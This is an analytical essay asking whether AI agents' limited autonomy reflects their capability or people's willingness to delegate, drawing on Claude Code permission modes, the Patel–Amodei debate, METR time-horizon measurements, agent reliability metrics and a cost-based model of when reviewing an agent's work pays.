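# Can capability and willingness to delegate be separated as limits on the autonomy of AI agents?

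## The question and the two simple answers

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model with access to software tools, that acts over several steps towards a goal. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user hands an agent a task of many steps, and the agent opens files, runs commands and writes or changes documents on its own. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an agent called Codex in April 2025, and its rival Anthropic sells one called Claude Code. Both began as tools for programmers.

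The usual explanation for why AI agents do not work alone for longer is either that they cannot yet do the work or that people will not yet let them. The first calls for better models and the second for more trust, but it is less clear that anyone can tell the two apart.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to replace an old payment library throughout her company's software. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. This mode was the default for a long time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. What would have to change for the agent to work for an hour while the programmer is at lunch?

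On one view, only the developer's permission seems to keep the agent from running for an hour. She can switch to a mode in which a second model checks the actions in her place, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would start in that mode. But the agent may not do useful work for the whole hour. If it misreads the old library in the tenth minute and spends the next fifty building on the mistake, she comes back to a mess. She may have been approving each step by hand because she had seen that happen before, in which case her caution would reflect the agent's capability as much as her own willingness to delegate.

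According to the same announcement, users approved 97% of the permission prompts, which complicates both answers. The agent's steps may nearly always have been fine, in which case checking them achieved little. Or many users may have stopped reading the prompts, as Anthropic suspects, in which case their approvals are poor evidence of how good the agent was or how far they trusted it.

*Autonomy* is how far an agent in actual use works without human direction or review. It depends on the deployment as well as the model, so the same model has little autonomy in Manual mode and a good deal when nobody is watching. *Capability* is what an agent can complete under stated conditions, including its tools, access and success rate. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably it succeeds, and how limited the harm is when it fails. An agent that swaps the library cleanly on Monday and wrecks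 the same job on Tuesday has shown that it can do the work, but it isn't reliable. To *delegate* a task is to hand it over, and the willingness that matters for autonomy is that of a user, employer, developer or regulator to let the agent act without review.

### The capability answer

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues bluntly that AI has brought firms little value outside coding because models lack the abilities they would need to be broadly valuable. Other people attribute this to the time every new technology takes to spread, or "diffuse". Patel calls that explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse for what the models can't do.

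Patel's argument starts from hiring. Firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow, good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. An AI with a worker's abilities should be far easier to take on. It could read the company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what other copies had already learned, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start more without running the risk again. Patel thinks that if such AIs existed, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, given that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. Firms spend far less than that, so he concludes that the models are nowhere near as capable as the workers. He also borrows a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy straight away, and that an AI that could do what they do would too.

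The ability Patel mainly has in mind is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is easy to train for. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a human assistant picks these things up. He has also spent years trying to build tools that would, for instance, choose the best clips from a transcript. The models do "a seven-out-of-ten job", he cannot coach them as he would an employee, and he still hires people. This is one person's experience, but it is a clear example of someone eager to delegate who is held back by what the models can do.

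The revenue figure in the argument has aged. Patel put the laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude too low for human-level workers. By the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's annualised revenue stood at $50 billion and Anthropic was taking in more. Set the two together against the $50 trillion that Patel gives for the world's wages and the shortfall is a factor of roughly 500, under three orders of magnitude. It is still enormous, so the argument survives the correction. The same report describes a surge in OpenAI's sales after it launched GPT-6 in September and a stall after the weak debut of GPT-6.2, which fits Patel's view rather well, since customers' general attitude to AI is unlikely to have swung twice in a few months. (Some of them may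 just have moved to a competitor.)

The hiring comparison, however, concerns an AI that matches a human worker. Slow uptake can show that today's models do not match one, but not that people already use them for everything they can do. An agent can be much less capable than an employee and still go unused for tasks it would do well.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, Patel put the argument to Anthropic's chief executive, who answered with the example of his company's own product, Claude Code. Amodei said that it is very easy to set up and that a developer at a large company has no reason to adopt it later than one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt such tools many months earlier. At a large company, he said, the product has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews, and someone has to provision it for everyone. Leaders who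 are far from the technology have to decide that it makes sense to spend, say, $50 million, and then explain to people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will get it. Even after that, someone has to change security permissions and rewrite the old software that checks code before release.

Amodei describes two fast exponential curves. The first is the capability of the models. The second, which lags behind it, is their spread through the economy, which he sees as faster than for any earlier technology but not instant. He points to Anthropic's revenue, which grew from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

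Amodei disputes Patel's premise that an AI is easier for a firm to take on than a human. He leaves most of Patel's other premises unchallenged, including that firms put up with the trouble of hiring humans. An agent can read all of a company's files in minutes, but that doesn't help while the legal department is still deciding whether it may read them. Firms have long-standing routines for bringing in a new employee, with contracts, managers and a settled understanding of who is responsible for what. Most have had little time to develop any for agents.

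The comparison between start-ups and large firms is useful because both can buy the same model, so the difference in timing must come mostly from something else. Capability still depends on conditions, though, and a model that does well in a start-up's small new codebase may do worse in thirty years of accumulated banking software. But a lag of months cannot account for a shortfall of several hundredfold, and Amodei does not claim that it does. When Patel objected to people who say that only diffusion stands between us and AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Patel takes to mean something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs), Amodei said he did not believe that we were basically there. He also volunteered that one thing "actually blocking deployment" was computer use, the ability to operate a screen as a person does. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark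 of such tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter, but he still thought the skill had to pass "a point of reliability". Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, so the two disagree less than the word "cope" suggests.

### The willingness answer

OpenAI calls the opposite answer the "capability overhang". Its report *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how much a typical person uses them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment*, a post from the same month, describes a different gap, between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. The two gaps can differ because someone may use a tool fully and still gain little if the slow part of her job lies elsewhere.

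The company's executives took up the theme, and so did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treats it as the industry's new story about itself. In February OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told a conference that closing the gap between what the models can do and how people use them was the biggest story in AI that year. According to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he thinks employees give AI tasks that are either too small, such as a web search, or too big, such as a billion-dollar problem. The second half of this complaint fits poorly with the first, because a task that is too big for the model is one it cannot do, and better users would respond by asking less of it.

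OpenAI measured the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem. Among subscribers to the same Plus plan, the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. Among active, paying users of the Enterprise version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried the reasoning models. These figures compare users with each other, and OpenAI grants that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the ceiling of what the tools can do. This is a serious limitation, since that ceiling is one side of the gap being measured. The median subscriber may also use fewer tokens simply because their work does not call for long reasoning.

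The technology analyst Benedict Evans is more skeptical of the idea. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting the lack of clear "product-market fit", meaning a product that people want enough to keep using. ChatGPT had between 800 and 900 million weekly users when he wrote, but only 5% paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025, or under three a day. If a person cannot think of anything to do with the chatbot this week, Evans sees no strong reason to expect a better model to change that. She may not know what to ask, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for her work however good the model is.

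His figures are about a chatbot, and agents look somewhat different. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), summarising the study by Johnston and colleagues, notes that few individuals use Codex but that those who do use it heavily. In a small sample, 25.6% had handed over at least one piece of work that a model estimated would take a human more than eight hours. That doesn't mean the agent worked unsupervised for eight hours, but these people have clearly found a use for the product. Evans's objection also matters because it raises the possibility that the fault lies in the product, in which case neither a more able model nor a more trusting user would help much.

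OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents, so they gain from saying that the agents are ready and customers are slow to use them, as in Amodei's account of legal departments and OpenAI's of an overhang. This does not make either account false, but it is a reason to give more weight to concessions such as Amodei's about computer use. The same caution applies to the finding of Johnston and colleagues that Codex use is nearly universal inside OpenAI and lower and more uneven outside. Chatterji co-wrote the paper, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that the company selling the agent is also measuring its success. Internal use rose from roughly 40% of staff in August 2025 to nearly 98% by the time of the paper. This rise may not show what would happen elsewhere once the obstacles were removed, because OpenAI's employees are an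 unusual workforce with their own product at hand, and the models improved over the same months. OpenAI's later data also suggest that better ability itself increases use. Its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) finds that larger gains on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, go with faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's frontier models.

### Not using an agent and not trusting it

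The overhang figures measure use, and low use is weak evidence of unwillingness to delegate. OpenAI's possible explanations for the differences between countries include connectivity, subscription prices, digital skills and the mix of industries, none of which is a refusal to delegate. An Enterprise user who has never opened the data analysis tool can hardly have judged it unreliable from experience. Another person may know and trust an agent but find that it costs more than the job is worth. A third may work in an office where the agent can't reach the database it needs and nobody has a free month to connect it. All of them might let an agent work alone if somebody showed them the tool, paid for it or connected it, and reassurance about its safety would change nothing.

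The delays Amodei lists need to be sorted in the same way. Giving 3,000 developers access takes work. Persuading leaders to spend the money depends on the price and on what they know. The security review is harder to classify because it is partly paperwork and partly a judgement about whether to let an agent act on the firm's systems. To the extent that this judgement causes the delay, the employer is unwilling to delegate, even if every developer wants to.

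People can also use an agent heavily while delegating little to it. Our programmer in Manual mode may use Claude Code all day and approve every command herself. She would look like an enthusiast in usage statistics, yet she gives the agent almost no autonomy. Anthropic's term "deployment overhang" fits the question better, since it refers to the autonomy that models could handle but do not exercise in practice.

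Even with price, ignorance and integration set aside, the two simple answers work only if ability and willingness are separate, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. The programmer's willingness to leave the agent alone depends on how often she has seen it succeed. How often it succeeds depends in part on how much people use it, because developers improve it using records of its work in the field. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have described this loop between adoption and innovation. The company that designs the product can also change both at once. For instance, adding a way to undo the agent's mistakes makes its failures less harmful and makes it less risky for her to leave it working over lunch.

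## Why a capability figure depends on the reliability demanded

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely shared measure of what agents can do, called the *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The programmer might start with this measure to find out how large a job Claude Code could handle over lunch, but she would first have to choose a success rate, and the answer depends heavily on her choice.

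### From test results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take.

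They then ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents pass less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The other two numbers, h and β, take whatever values fit that agent best. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls off. With a high β the agent passes nearly everything shorter than h and fails nearly everything longer, while with a low β its success tapers slowly. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

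T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty, in terms of how long a human would take, and not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is also new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix real issues in METR's own software. A job that the programmer could finish in twenty minutes, because she knows the payment system, may therefore count as several hours on METR's scale.

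### One model, two very different horizons

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, the highest METR had then recorded, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. How much Opus 4.5 improved on those models therefore depends on the success rate required.

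Most of the earlier models had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5 the factor is nearly eleven. A simple theory by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, helps to show how odd that is. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work, however far it has already got. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at a success rate q follows directly:

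T(q) = T(50%) × ln q / ln 0.5

At 80% reliability, Ord's formula multiplies the 50% horizon by 0.32, or roughly a third, because three stretches with an 80% chance of success each have about a 51% chance of all succeeding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the 15 METR measured, given the noise. For Opus 4.5 it gives 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The table compares Ord's formula with METR's curve for Opus 4.5, using the slope implied by the model's two published horizons (a β of about 0.58).

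| Success rate demanded | Ord's constant failure rate | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | about 7 min |
| 99% | about 4 min | about 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure for Opus 4.5 is an extrapolation rather than a finding, obtained by extending the curve far beyond the success rates for which METR reports horizons. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

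Ord has since stopped assuming a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that the risk fell for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord writes that this agreement across models persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail once they survive the early part of a task. With a typical value for the extra parameter (0.6) and the same 50% horizon, the Weibull formula gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. This is closer to METR's estimate of 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted by a constant rate, but Ord remains puzzled by the model's results and suspects noise.

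Part of the gap may come from how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) illustrated this in a March note with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. The headline 50% horizon can therefore fall by hours when an agent fails fewer easy tasks.

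Task length is also a rough guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. If so, a small change in success rate can move a horizon in that range by many minutes. The 27-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 is near the top of that range.

At 99% reliability, even the choice of curve greatly changes the estimated time horizon. Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well and nearly agree between 20% and 80% reliability. At 99%, however, Ord reports that the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates of around one in ten thousand would take more than ten thousand tasks, while METR has about 230.

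### The later figures and their ceiling

METR's March note gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The corrections in the same note imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. Without the tasks METR has made public, the 50% horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

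The measure had too few long tasks for the newest models. In January METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none exceeded 30 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful.

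OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence from real work. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents thus failed on most tasks of two to eight hours, well short of the 12-hour horizon METR had measured for an older model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, takes the company's data as evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in practice. But real research is messier than METR's tests, so the two sets of figures also describe different work.

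### How tolerance of failure enters the figure

Suppose the programmer uses Opus 4.5 and leaves it unsupervised only on jobs that METR would rate at half an hour. Someone who has read the 50% figure will conclude that she is using about a tenth of what the agent can do, and that her willingness to delegate is the limit. Someone who has read the 80% figure will conclude that she has already reached the limit of the agent's capability. They disagree about whether she should accept failure half the time or a fifth of the time. If she needs 99% reliability, half an hour is probably far too long, though nobody knows by how much.

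The capability figure therefore already includes some of what people call willingness to delegate. Someone who says that agents "can do" five-hour tasks but that users are slow to delegate them is assuming that users should accept a 50% success rate. The relevant horizon for the programmer is the one at her own delegation threshold, the success rate above which leaving a task unreviewed is worth the risk.

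One could object that this dependence concerns only how people summarise the agent. Opus 4.5 has some chance of completing each task, and that chance does not fall when people demand more reliability. On this view, the agent's capability is the entire curve of success rate against task length, and people's tolerance for failure only selects a point on it.

The objection is largely right. Capability and tolerance can be separated if METR or a developer publishes the curve and lets users apply their own thresholds. But the curve depends on how success is defined, and that definition can also contain a tolerance. Some of METR's eight-hour tasks have a continuous score, and an agent passes if it matches the average of humans who worked for seven to nine hours. A stricter pass mark would lower the curve. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole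 than when an automatic test scores it. The curve is therefore higher for a programmer who accepts any code that passes the tests than for one who also requires the code to be readable.

The 99% figure is missing because nobody has measured the agent's success rate on very short tasks well. That rate does not depend on how much failure anyone will tolerate. A user who wants 99% reliability and hesitates to delegate may be cautious, but she also lacks information that even METR does not have.

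### What a success rate leaves out

A 50% success rate can also describe quite different agents. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell which tasks the model always passes can safely delegate those, but she would have to check everything if the model had a 50% chance of passing each task.

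Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure this difference. The group, which includes Narayanan, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs produce the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost similar amounts.
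- **Robustness** covers how well the agent copes with faulty tools, changes in data formats and rewordings of the same instruction.
- **Predictability** covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures, with a third metric that combines the two.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results when it does.

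To measure outcome consistency, the researchers ran every task five times. An agent's score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeded, and its overall score is the average across tasks. Five successes give a score of 1, and so do five failures, because the outcome was the same each time. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Two agents could each succeed in 60% of their runs on the same ten tasks but differ widely in consistency. The first always completes six of the tasks and never completes the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second completes each task three times out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, although the first is much easier to delegate to once its user has learned which tasks it can complete.

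Five runs give a coarse measure of consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, because luck makes some of its results look consistent. The metric is also less independent of capability than the paper suggests. Agents with middling success rates can be consistent or inconsistent, but those with success rates near the top must be consistent. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at every task, for example, scores about 0.96.

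The study covers 15 models from three companies, released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 in two settings, o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo
- Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and the 3.5 and 3 versions of Claude Haiku

The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Many models performed well when a tool broke but did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Calibration, the match between confidence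 and success, improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. The overall score leaves out safety because averaging it in could hide rare disasters.

The paper tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and acknowledges that this is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The published version also corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's outcome-consistency calculation, so figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong. The newest models tested predate GPT-6. OpenAI's October figures are more recent and show fast gains on real work, but they are success rates and do not show whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it again.

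### Access is part of capability

These measurements also depend on what the testers let the agent use. METR connects each model to software that gives it tools, and it checks whether the model's token budget was large enough. People who attempt METR's tasks generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, agents could browse the web, run code and handle files on GAIA, and could issue refunds and change bookings on τ-bench. If the researchers had withheld the refund tool, every model would have failed the tasks that require a refund, however well it understood the customer.

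The researchers tested a mild version of this by making tools and logins fail at random 20% of the time, and most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. But an agent can get past a random login failure by retrying, which does not help if the firm has never given it an account.

One can define capability as what the agent would do with every tool and permission it needs. This definition excludes the employer's decisions and is a reasonable way to compare models, but it describes a particular deployment only if the employer has granted that access. Otherwise the same model has two measured capabilities, one with the access and one without, and the employer's decision causes the difference.

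For example, to check its work on the programmer's payment library, the agent needs credentials to run test payments on the payment provider's test system. Suppose the security team refuses to issue them to an AI. The agent writes the new code without testing it, and more of its attempts fail. The team can then cite this poor success record as its reason for refusing, even though the refusal helped produce it.

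## Willingness to delegate and how far it follows observed reliability

The programmer can work out her delegation threshold from two costs: that of checking the agent's work and that of missing a mistake. Suppose that reviewing one job costs her v, mostly in time, and that her review catches every failure. A failure that gets through because she skipped the review costs her L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, skipping reviews saves her v on every job and costs her (1 − p) × L on average. Skipping pays when

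p > 1 − v/L

If a review costs $10 and a missed failure costs $200, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 95%. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, each unreviewed job would cost her $20 on average, twice the price of a review. If it succeeds 97% of the time, each would cost her $6 on average, so she wastes $4 on every job she still reviews.

The threshold depends on the task as much as on the person. If a missed failure costs only $20, such as a clumsy code comment that a colleague will soon notice and fix, 50% reliability is enough. If it costs $10,000, such as a new payment library charging customers twice, she needs 99.9%. She can therefore reasonably let the same agent do the first task unsupervised but not the second.

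*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists features of a task that bear on how to delegate it. Two of them, reversibility and verifiability, correspond closely to L and v. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. Nobody can take back a financial trade or an email to a customer, so L is high. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people can delegate easily checked tasks without trusting the agent much. But a low v also raises the threshold, because someone who can check a job in ten seconds should keep checking until the agent almost never fails. The agent then gets plenty of work but little autonomy, unless software does the checking. An automatic test that catches a failure and makes the agent retry raises the success rate of the work that reaches the programmer,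 without taking any of her time.

If a reviewer catches only a share c of the failures, each review prevents less loss, and the threshold falls to 1 − v/(cL). At c = 0.5, it drops from 95% to 90%. A reviewer who misses more failures therefore has less reason to review, which is a concern for firms that rely on tired reviewers as their safeguard.

### Three kinds of refusal

Suppose that the programmer's threshold is 95% and she refuses to leave the agent unreviewed. If the agent succeeds only 90% of the time and she knows it, her refusal is *justified caution*. If it succeeds 97% of the time but she believes the figure is 90%, she has a *mistaken belief*. If she knows the figure is 97% and still refuses, because she wants to answer for the work herself or values doing it, she has a *remaining preference*, which is reluctance that neither her threshold nor the agent's reliability explains.

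The three differ a good deal in how they depend on capability, but they look the same from outside. In each case, usage records would show a person who reviews everything, and a survey might record her as someone who doesn't trust AI.

Justified caution depends directly on the agent's success rate. If the rate rises from 90% to 96%, the user's reason for refusing goes away, and she only has to be convinced that the rate has risen. Calling this a limit on willingness is misleading, since she is as willing as the agent's record warrants. It isn't purely a limit on capability either, because the same 90% agent would be good enough for someone who loses $50 per missed failure.

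A programmer's mistaken belief about an agent's reliability doesn't depend on what the agent can do today. If she underestimates the agent, raising its success rate from 97% to 99% won't change how much she delegates until she finds out. But her belief probably came from jobs that an earlier version spoiled, so it reflects what the agent could do in the past. A programmer can also overestimate an agent, believing that it succeeds 97% of the time when the true rate is 90%. She will then leave it unsupervised when she shouldn't, and better information would reduce its autonomy.

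Part of the remaining preference is justified caution, even though this preference seems the clearest case of something separate from capability. Tomašev and colleagues stress that delegation assigns responsibility and authority along with the work, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Suppose a failure costs the firm $200 and the programmer would also suffer embarrassment and lost standing equivalent to $300. Her own L is then $500 and her threshold is 98%. Refusing to delegate at 97% is sensible given what she stands to lose, and she would delegate to a slightly more reliable agent.

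Other reasons to keep reviewing would remain however much the agent improved. She may enjoy the work, learn from reading the code, or think that a person should look at anything that moves customers' money. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) summarises a framework by Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan that lists motivation, difficulty, risk and trust as the factors that shape people's willingness to hand a task to an AI. The formula can represent such a motive. If reviewing is worth $5 to her beyond the time it takes, v is −$5 and the threshold is 102.5%, which no agent can reach.

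One test is whether she would hand the job over to an agent that never failed. If she would, her refusal depends, directly or indirectly, on capability. Her refusal is a preference in the strict sense, fully independent of what agents can do, only if she would still refuse such an agent.

The usual definition of trust combines willingness to delegate with beliefs about capability. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because of what one expects of that party. In their model, those expectations are based on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. The claim that trust, in this sense, is holding back AI agents may be true, but it already includes people's beliefs about capability, so it can't serve as an alternative to the claim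 that the agents aren't good enough.

### How much evidence a threshold requires

The programmer does not know p. She has a record of jobs that went well or badly, and she has to infer the success rate from it. The simplest way to model this is to suppose that before the first job she considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives an expected success rate of

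(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Her average loss is proportional to the failure rate, so she can compare this expected rate directly with her threshold. It is exactly 95% after 18 successes in a row and rises above that, to 20/21, after the 19th. With one failure, she needs 38 successes instead of 19. The table gives the figures for other stakes, with the cost of a review fixed at $10.

| Cost of a missed failure | Threshold | Successes needed with no failure | Successes needed with one failure |
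|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90% | 9 | 18 |
| $200 | 95% | 19 | 38 |
| $1,000 | 99% | 99 | 198 |
| $10,000 | 99.9% | 999 | 1,998 |

A user who gives an agent ten jobs a week can justify a 95% reliability threshold in two weeks, but needs almost two years to justify 99.9%. The developer will have replaced the model several times by then. For high-stakes work, no single user can gather enough evidence about one model from her own experience. She has to rely on other people's records, and METR's do not extend to 99% reliability.

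Luck can also mislead programmers about an agent's reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 97% has only a 56% chance of completing its first 19 jobs without a failure. So of a hundred programmers who start using it, about 44 will see at least one failure and go on reviewing its work, although they could already stop. An agent with a true rate of 90% has a 14% chance of the same perfect start, so about 14 programmers in a hundred will stop reviewing its work when they should continue. Both groups have reasoned correctly from what they saw, so their mistaken beliefs do not require any prejudice for or against machines.

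The model also assumes that all jobs are alike, which they aren't. Nineteen small, tidy edits are weak evidence of whether the agent can replace a payment library. Similarly, when a new version of the agent comes out, the programmer has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

### What people do with the evidence

The arithmetic describes an ideal reasoner, but psychologists have long doubted that people treat machines this way. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues called people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju summarise the idea in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), writing that a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, even when the algorithm is better than the alternative.

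A sharp loss of trust after a failure can be justified, however. With a uniform prior, five straight successes give an expected success rate of 86%, and one failure cuts it to 75%. After fifty successes, the same failure cuts it only from 98% to 96%. An early mistake should therefore reduce trust far more than a late one, so showing aversion requires comparing the actual loss of trust with the correct amount of updating.

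Biswas and colleagues made this comparison for AI assistance. They recruited 240 American adults online, and each did ten rounds of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In every round the participant chose to answer alone or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

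Their beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes (a ratio of 0.52). If the programmer counted each success as half a success, she would need 37 straight successes to pass 95%, where an ideal reasoner needs 19. This is only an illustration, since ten rounds per task can't show how people behave over a long record. The ratio also pools reactions to successes and failures, so it doesn't show whether failures weigh more heavily. But it does suggest that people's beliefs lag behind changes in an agent's reliability, whether it improves or gets worse.

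Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A participant who ended one task with a belief ten points higher began the next about three points higher, although the researchers had set the accuracies separately. The paper treats a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict, because the participants were dealing with one assistant and competence at one task is usually some evidence of competence at another. That inference misled them here, and in ordinary use it could lead somebody to refuse an agent a job it would do well because it had failed at a different one.

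The experiment gives fairly strong evidence that belief affects delegation. With self-confidence held constant, believing the assistant to be ten points more accurate raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth. With that belief held constant, ten points more self-confidence lowered the odds by about a seventh. This fits a model Lee and Moray proposed in 1992, in which operators weigh their trust in an automatic system against their confidence in doing the job by hand. A person who simply compared the two would give them equal and opposite weight. The estimated weights are 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence, which differ in size by about the margin of error on either. Participants delegated reasonably given their beliefs, though those beliefs were often wrong.

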